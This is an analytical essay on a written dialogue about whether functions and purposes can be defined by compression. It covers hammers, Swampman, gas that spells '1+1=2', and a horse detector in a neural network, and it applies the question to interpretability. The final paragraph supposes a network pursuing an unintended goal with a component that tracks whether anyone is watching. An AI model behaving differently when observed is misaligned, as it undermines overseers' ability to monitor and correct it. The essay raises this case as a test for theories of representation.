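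The same paper points to a technical problem that the dialogue doesn't mention. Any general programming language can express a routine that tries every option and keeps the best, so someone could rewrite the argmax as an ordinary program of another form by including that routine. The routine's length is fixed, so the argmax can never be shorter by more than that length, however complicated the data. Wentworth would need either a way to recognise an argmax written in another form or a penalty for something besides length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But if agents' search goes unpenalised, almost everything may look like an agent, so they suggest compensating with a larger penalty on goals, for example by counting their length twice.

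The water-blocking rock in *Discovering Agents* is a harder case because it happens to be exactly the right size for its pipe. For someone who already knows the pipe's dimensions, "the shape that best blocks this pipe" could easily be the shortest description of the rock. Wentworth would then have to say that the rock's function is to block the pipe, much as he says that the washed-up driftwood is supposed to fit together.

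The paper avoids this result by asking whether a system would have behaved differently if its actions had had different effects. The rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider, so it fails this test. A finished thermostat wouldn't change either if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so it passes only if the process that created it counts as part of the system. Applied to functions, this test would exclude the rock but require considering the history that Kumar wanted to leave out.

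### A network that plays Go

Petersen asks for a simple model of something that is best compressed by describing it as the result of optimisation. Wentworth suggests the weights of a neural network trained to play Go, meaning the numbers that determine how the network responds to a position. Petersen takes this to mean that someone told the network's size and its loss, the score that training reduces, would be most of the way to recovering the weights. Wentworth replies, as a slight correction, that the weights would still look quite random because training starts from random values, but that nobody could further compress what this description leaves out. He says the example is "very likely" to work but gives no calculation.

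Petersen describes a training run, which is a different program from an argmax. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps and stops at a good network. An argmax program would leave out these steps and define its output as the weights that play best.

In practice, the record of the training run may well be the shorter program. As Wentworth acknowledges, computers usually generate the "random" starting values from a short number called a seed. With the seed, the training code and the data, one could in principle recover every weight exactly by repeating the run. But this short description tells us how the network came about, just as initial conditions and physical laws do for a rock.

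If the starting values really are random, the comparison is closer, and it depends on how training chooses among good networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, discuss the volume hypothesis, which holds that training favours the kinds of low-loss networks that take up the most space among all possible weights. In the strongest version, training is equivalent to drawing weights at random, with a preference for low loss. The details of the run would then add nothing, and the shortest description would look much like Wentworth's quantilisation. Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that training selects regions of good networks in proportion to their size, but that the choice within a region also depends on the training method. If so, recording the method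 saves some bits beyond those saved by the objective alone.

The same paper estimates the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, at one in 10^360,000,000, equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits. Naming an objective would save fewer bits, because networks that behave differently can predict text equally well. Still, the rules of Go are tiny by comparison, so Wentworth is probably right that naming the objective gives a shorter description than listing the weights. He hasn't shown that it gives a shorter description than a record of the training run, which his definition requires.

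Orseau and colleagues use the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network chooses strong moves even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line and predicts a great deal, though not the network's mistakes. The example works better for the network's moves than for its weights. A hammer makes no moves, so one has to find its function in its shape and materials.

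### Gas that spells "1+1=2"

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (November 2025), Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if there is an optimiser in its past, such as a person or natural selection. It is structurally optimised if one can predict its structure well by assuming that something optimised it, whatever its actual past. The selected-effect account uses the historical sense, and Wentworth's definition uses the structural one. Swampman and the washed-up driftwood are optimised only in the structural sense.

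Demski raises a cloud of gas as a difficult case for the structural sense. Gas atoms pass through so many arrangements, and the universe contains so much gas, that some of it will at some point spell "1+1=2". If structure is all that matters, this accidental arrangement means that one plus one equals two.

One possible defence is that the gas doesn't really look optimised, because anyone who expected to find messages in gas would predict gas very badly. Demski thinks this defence probably fails, because we need to be able to consider things individually, and the hypothesis of a message does very well for that one patch of gas at that moment. In a footnote he is less sure, and wonders whether we have to consider an object in its context, depending on what the theory is for.

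Suppose that a message like the one in the route example turns up by chance in one patch of gas in a billion. In a description of all billion patches, it takes about 30 bits to say which patch has the message, and this cancels whatever the message could save. A description of that patch alone doesn't need those bits. Wentworth treats driftwood both ways. He finds no purpose in the scattered pieces, which he considers along with the rest of the world's driftwood, but he finds one in the washed-up pile, which he considers by itself. His definition therefore needs a rule for how much of the world to describe at once, and the dialogue doesn't give one.

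Demski calls the choice between the two senses "a take-your-pick situation". The historical sense excludes the gas, but also Swampman's first thoughts. The structural sense includes both, and has the advantage of not requiring every purpose to be traced back to an original source. Demski adds that there are many other notions of optimisation and that a more careful study might reverse some of his conclusions.

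James Diacoumis, who commented on the post, wants to say that Swampman's thoughts have meaning and the message in the gas does not. He proposes that a signal has meaning when one mechanism produces it and another uses it. For example, a frog's visual system produces a signal that its motor system uses to aim the tongue. Nothing in the gas produces or uses the message, and if someone read it, the meaning would come from the reader. Swampman has all the mechanisms that an ordinary person has, so his thoughts have meaning even though he has no history. Diacoumis concedes that without a history it may be unclear which user determines what a signal means.

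A similar condition on functions would bring Wentworth's definition closer to the organisational account. Swampman's heart would still pass, but the washed-up driftwood wouldn't, because nothing uses the way it fits together. Wentworth would then have to give up his claim that the pile has a purpose.

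## Two doubts: who is observing, and what counts as failure

### How objective a function should be

Kumar's first reaction to the compression definition is that it may be "too objective". People can disagree about whether a hammer that now only holds a door open is still for driving nails, but nobody thinks it is for floating. Kumar wants an account that allows for ambiguity in the first case but not in the second. He suspects that simple information-theoretic definitions of purpose lose something subjective about how people form concepts.

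Some invented figures illustrate the worry. Suppose one in ten solid objects of a hammer's size would hold a door open as well as the hammer does, but only one in a billion would drive nails as well. Knowing how good the hammer is at holding doors saves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits in describing it, while knowing how good it is at driving nails saves log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 29.9 bits. If each objective takes 10 bits to state, driving nails shortens the description by 19.9 bits and holding doors doesn't shorten it. By this measure, the hammer is for driving nails and is not a doorstop, whoever owns it and whatever they do with it, although Kumar had said that it was a doorstop all along.

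The dialogue suggests three ways the observer could matter. One is that several programs may be about equally short, and Kumar thinks the ambiguity might then lie in choosing among them. Petersen had the same idea independently. He connects it with Dennett, since different optimisations could compress a thing to different standards for different purposes, and no single deep fact would settle what the thing is for. This might fit a stone blade that would cut meat and scrape hides equally well. But whether two programs tie depends on the blade, not on who is looking at it, and on the figures above, the programs for the doorstop are not close to equal in length.

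Another suggestion is that the observer chooses the programming language, or, as theorists usually put it, the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A language with a single short word for "nail-driver" would give hammers a very short description. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most the length of a translator between them, but that could easily be more than the 20 bits at stake in the hammer example. Petersen, who would like functions to be as objective as possible, thinks this already leaves plenty of subjectivity. Kumar doubts that it is detailed enough, and says that putting all the subjectivity there "never felt right".

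Wentworth makes the suggestion that satisfies Kumar, which is to take the observer's background knowledge into account. An objective only has to be short when described using things the observer's model of the world already has short names for, so observers who know different things can find different functions. For example, the van driver's route had a short description only for someone with the map.

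Kumar calls the result "Mind-independent mind-dependent ontologies". An ontology here is the set of things and kinds into which a mind divides the world. The starting point is arbitrary and might be one person's mind, a culture or an evolutionary history, but given a starting point, there is an objective fact about which patterns are real. Petersen places this between a "God's-eye-view deep fact" and the idea that a thing has a function because somebody thinks so. Someone who has the map but has never compared the possible routes can be wrong about what the driver's route was optimised for, because the short description exists whether or not they have found it.

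Mathematically, having the map differs little from choosing a language with the map built in, because both shorten descriptions in much the same way. The advantage of using the map is that one can investigate what a person or a culture knows, while the theory doesn't determine which language is theirs.

Even so, background knowledge doesn't fully explain the hammer example. A carpenter and a neighbour who props a door open with a hammer may know the same things about hammers, nails and doors, and differ only in what they want to do. Unless their plans count as background knowledge, the hammer has the same function for both of them under the definition. The definition also falls short of what Kumar first hoped for, because it makes function a relation between a thing and a body of knowledge, though he had said that the answer might involve an observer.

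A reader of the dialogue thinks people get confused here because they leave themselves out of their own concepts. Whether a shop is nearby depends on where the speaker is, but people just say "nearby". The reader points out that people can take any concept that is relative to their own model of the world and build the model into it, which programmers call currying. The concept then seems to describe the object alone. People will be confused if they feel that such a concept obviously exists but, on reflection, reject this way of making concepts. The reader aimed the comment mostly at Kumar, but it fits the position he reaches quite well. "The hammer is for driving nails" can be true even though it depends on an observer it doesn't mention.

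### Being supposed to pump

Near the end of the dialogue, Petersen says that showing that a heart resulted from optimisation, or that Swampman's heart is well modelled as if it had, might not be enough to show that the heart is *supposed to* pump blood. He then loses his train of thought, but the doubt matters because the three began discussing functions to find a standard that a thought could fail to meet.

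He had already described a dilemma about information theory. If the notion of information has a built-in standard, it can support an account of purposes but can't explain where standards come from. If it doesn't, it may not be enough to produce a standard. Counting bits seems to leave Wentworth with the second problem.

The compression definition does at least provide a standard that a damaged heart can fail to meet. Wentworth and Petersen returned to the subject in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, another written conversation, in April 2025. One reader commented that pumping explains a heart's design much better than thumping does, "even when all you have is a malfunctioning heart". A stopped heart still has its chambers and valves, so "good at pumping" still shortens its description, and a torn valve adds a few bits as an exception. A rock has no such structure to explain.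 The definition can therefore distinguish a broken pump from something that was never a pump, as long as enough of the structure survives.

But this only gives the heart a low score at pumping. That is a failure only if the heart is supposed to score well, which is what Petersen was asking about.

Kumar replies that Swampman's heart works, and that things which work for something we care about are supposed to keep working through the changes we care about. By that standard, a heart that stops working when its owner climbs the stairs has failed, because we want hearts to cope with stairs. What we care about is part of the background, so Kumar would get both the standard and the observer from the background. Petersen says he isn't sure he follows.

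This reply is hard to take literally, given Wentworth's own example. He warns that "should" often has a moral sense, and that the ambiguity makes Petersen's question sound deeper than it is. His example is the COVID-19 spike protein, which has a function we would much rather it didn't perform. If so, a spike protein that can't get the virus into a cell is defective even though nobody wants it to work, and Kumar's standard can't come only from what we care about. Petersen agrees that the standard isn't moral but says they still need one, and suggests "supposed to" as a neutral phrase. The new phrase avoids a possible confusion but doesn't explain where the standard comes from.

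Resilience may be more useful if the thing itself provides it. The LessWrong post *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* discusses systems with mechanisms that compensate for disturbances so that a signal keeps referring to the same thing. Those mechanisms imply a standard for when the system is broken or fooled, even if nobody designed them. A body similarly adjusts its heartbeat and repairs its tissues in ways that keep blood moving, which would make pumping the standard for Swampman's heart as well as an ordinary one. This is close to the organisational account of function. It doesn't work for a hammer, which does nothing to maintain itself.

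Another reader distinguishes three senses of "should". The engineer's concerns what a mechanism is for, the strategist's concerns predicting systems, and the preacher's is moral. The reader admits to having no concise way to express the difference between the first two. Petersen has roughly the same difficulty. If a heart is well modelled as optimised for pumping, we can expect it to pump, but he wants to know what makes it a heart that has gone wrong when it doesn't.

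### Where a standard applies and how things break it

Part of the answer may be that a standard applies only in certain conditions. One reader argues that every function needs a "zone of applicability". A heart is supposed to pump only within narrow ranges of temperature, oxygen, sugar and salts, which we expect and maintain, so a heart that stops in a body frozen solid needn't be defective. Likewise, saying that something evolved to do X means that mechanisms for doing X spread through reproduction in some particular niche.

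The reader thinks these zones are hard to work out from first principles. A superintelligence that had only predicted the structures of molecules might be very good at general problem-solving and still not know what a nail is, or that a person grips a hammer with the whole palm. People have the same trouble with the products of evolution, which the reader calls an alien optimisation process. This supports Wentworth's emphasis on background knowledge. The zone also fits naturally into his formula, since an argmax program states the constraints as well as the objective.

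A comment on Petersen's point that real norms can be broken uses game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone, but some players may have equally good options that they never take. A trembling-hand equilibrium adds a small chance that a player takes any given action by mistake, which gives a very simple model of norm violations as random errors. Evolutionarily stable strategies may be a better model, because rival strategies can't successfully invade a population that uses them, which builds enforcement into the equilibrium. This bears on a question in Kumar's opening notes about who or what enforces a norm.

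The same commenter concedes that neither model covers norms that people often violate. This problem is extreme for functions. Nearly every sperm cell fails to fertilise an egg, although that is what sperm are for, so failure can't just mean a rare departure from what usually happens.

In the longest comment on the dialogue, the commenter hopes to prove that whenever it is useful to regard something as having a purpose, we can also regard it as having beliefs. This would be a representation theorem, which shows that anything meeting certain conditions can be treated as having a certain structure. For example, a well-known representation theorem shows that a person whose preferences are consistent in specified ways acts as if maximising expected utility. The commenter thinks a theorem linking purposes to beliefs should help with interpretability.

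This claim is too strong, because it is useful to regard a hammer as having a purpose but not as having beliefs. Another comment suggests limiting it to structures that work to preserve themselves. Their beliefs would be the parts whose purpose is to match the world. This version excludes the hammer, but nobody in the discussion offers a proof of it.

### A horse detector that fires at a cow

Wentworth and Petersen apply the problem of failure to neural networks. They argue that interpretability researchers and philosophers of mind have basically the same task. The researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, much as philosophers ask what a collection of atoms in a brain represents. Both groups began by looking for causes and correlations. Petersen adds that alignment researchers would also like to infer a system's goals from its physical state, and that goals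 are a kind of representation.

Their main example adapts an old one, which Petersen tentatively credits to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. In their version, a network that cleans up grainy pictures has an internal pattern of activity for horses. It receives a dark picture of a cow, the horse pattern activates, and the network fills in the picture as a horse. We want to say that the network made a mistake.

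A researcher who relies on correlation can't easily say that the network is wrong when it takes a cow at night for a horse. According to Wentworth, most current methods look for a pattern that is active if and only if horses are involved, and this pattern fails that test because it is also active for the cow. It seems to mean "horse, or cow at night", which would make the network right. This is the disjunction problem again. Researchers call a pattern polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth suggests that some patterns may look polysemantic only because the network is sometimes wrong.

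The remedy they describe follows Millikan. If training optimised the pattern to be active exactly when horses are present, then it represents horses, even if training succeeded only imperfectly. Researchers would therefore have to study the selection pressures during training as well as the finished network. Wentworth doesn't necessarily think selection is the right basis for functions, but he says it at least addresses misrepresentation, which correlation doesn't, and so shows that the problem isn't hopeless.

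A reader doubts that past selection can settle even this example. If no picture of a cow at night came up before, nothing ever selected against responding to one. The reader proposes using future selection instead. Suppose a friend says, "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns," and the person's horse detector stops responding to cows at night. On this view, the earlier response was a malfunction because correction was going to remove it. Oddly, a network that nobody trains any further could never malfunction in this sense, because it faces no future selection of that sort.

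The compression definition offers a way to handle the cow without either history or the future, although Wentworth and Petersen don't try it. The constraints can help here as well, by explaining a habitual mistake without making it part of the function. Even the best horse detector that a small network could contain would respond to some cows in dark, grainy pictures. An objective of detecting horses, together with those constraints, would predict such mistakes without making them correct. If the constraints didn't predict them, the definition could give the wrong answer. Suppose adding "or cow at night" to the objective adds 15 bits to the description, and listing each unexplained response adds 5. From the fourth cow onwards, changing the objective gives a shorter description, and the mistake becomes part of the function. Researchers would have to measure whether detecting horses under those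 constraints is the shorter description of any real network.

Another reader rejects purposes altogether and defines error as bad prediction. If the active pattern leads the network to predict brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, the pattern may mean "horse, or cow at night". If it leads the network to predict a horse with confidence, and a torch then reveals a cow, the network was wrong. The reader also wants perceptions to count as right or wrong when they make no difference to survival, as when someone tells a star from a comet. A further comment similarly suggests that beliefs are only ever about future observations. Wentworth appears to have replied that this is "much closer to my own take", and that he and Petersen occasionally argue about it.

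This is a good test for the cow, and researchers can carry it out, but it assumes that we already know what the network predicts. Something has to make a pattern of activity a prediction of brown fur rather than of "brown fur, or patches in the dark". If the network was trained by scoring its predictions, the obvious answer is that training optimised the output to match the data. The last step of the explanation then relies on purpose again, though only for the output and not for every pattern inside the network.

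That would also help with a worry about components. One commenter asks whether training puts pressure on any particular component. A network could recognise objects perfectly using components that each respond to "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Another commenter points out that later parts of a network may correct an early detector's mistakes, and that a researcher's measuring tool may have mixed cats with raccoons when the network did not. So before calling a component mistaken, a researcher needs evidence that it has a job of its own and that the tool has identified it correctly.

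### What people use a network for

Petersen is less sure how to apply the idea to language models. If a model produces the sentence "The earth is flat", we can call that an error, but only by our standards, much as a false sentence in Wikipedia is false because of how people read it. He suggests that the model may be doing well by its own standard, predicting the next piece of text. He wants a sense in which the model itself is wrong that doesn't depend on an interpreter.

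Philosophers who apply teleosemantics to AI mostly look for that standard in training. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), argue that fine-tuning on people's preferences can give a model's internal states functions that involve the world and not just text. They think training on text alone may also do this in limited domains. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026), is sceptical, arguing that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force when applied to systems selected for adequate language.

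Iwan Williams's *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, scheduled for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference on 2 July 2026, proposes basing an AI system's functions on people's intentions instead of its training history. In Williams's account, a system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting text, so it fails when it says that the earth is flat.

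This is hard to extend to the parts inside, because engineers don't know what most of them do. Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and Williams argues that forming plates was therefore the minerals' function. Likewise, if a component of a network does something that contributes to what people use the whole system for, doing that is its function. A component whose function is to carry information about horses misrepresents when it fails to do so.

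This resembles Cummins's account, but Williams adds a standard: people's intentions determine what the whole system is supposed to do. He also argues that his account suits interpretability better than one based on training history, since researchers usually want to explain how a network performs the tasks people now use it for and predict where it will fail.

Williams can therefore explain errors that Petersen found puzzling, but he uses the outside standard that Petersen hoped to avoid. If two companies use the same network for different purposes, the same pattern of activity could represent different things at each company. The account also seems weakest where safety researchers would most like to use it. Suppose a network has learned to pursue a goal nobody intended, and one of its components tracks whether anyone is watching. That component may contribute nothing to what people use the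 network for. If so, it would have no deployment function, and Williams's account would not explain what it represents.
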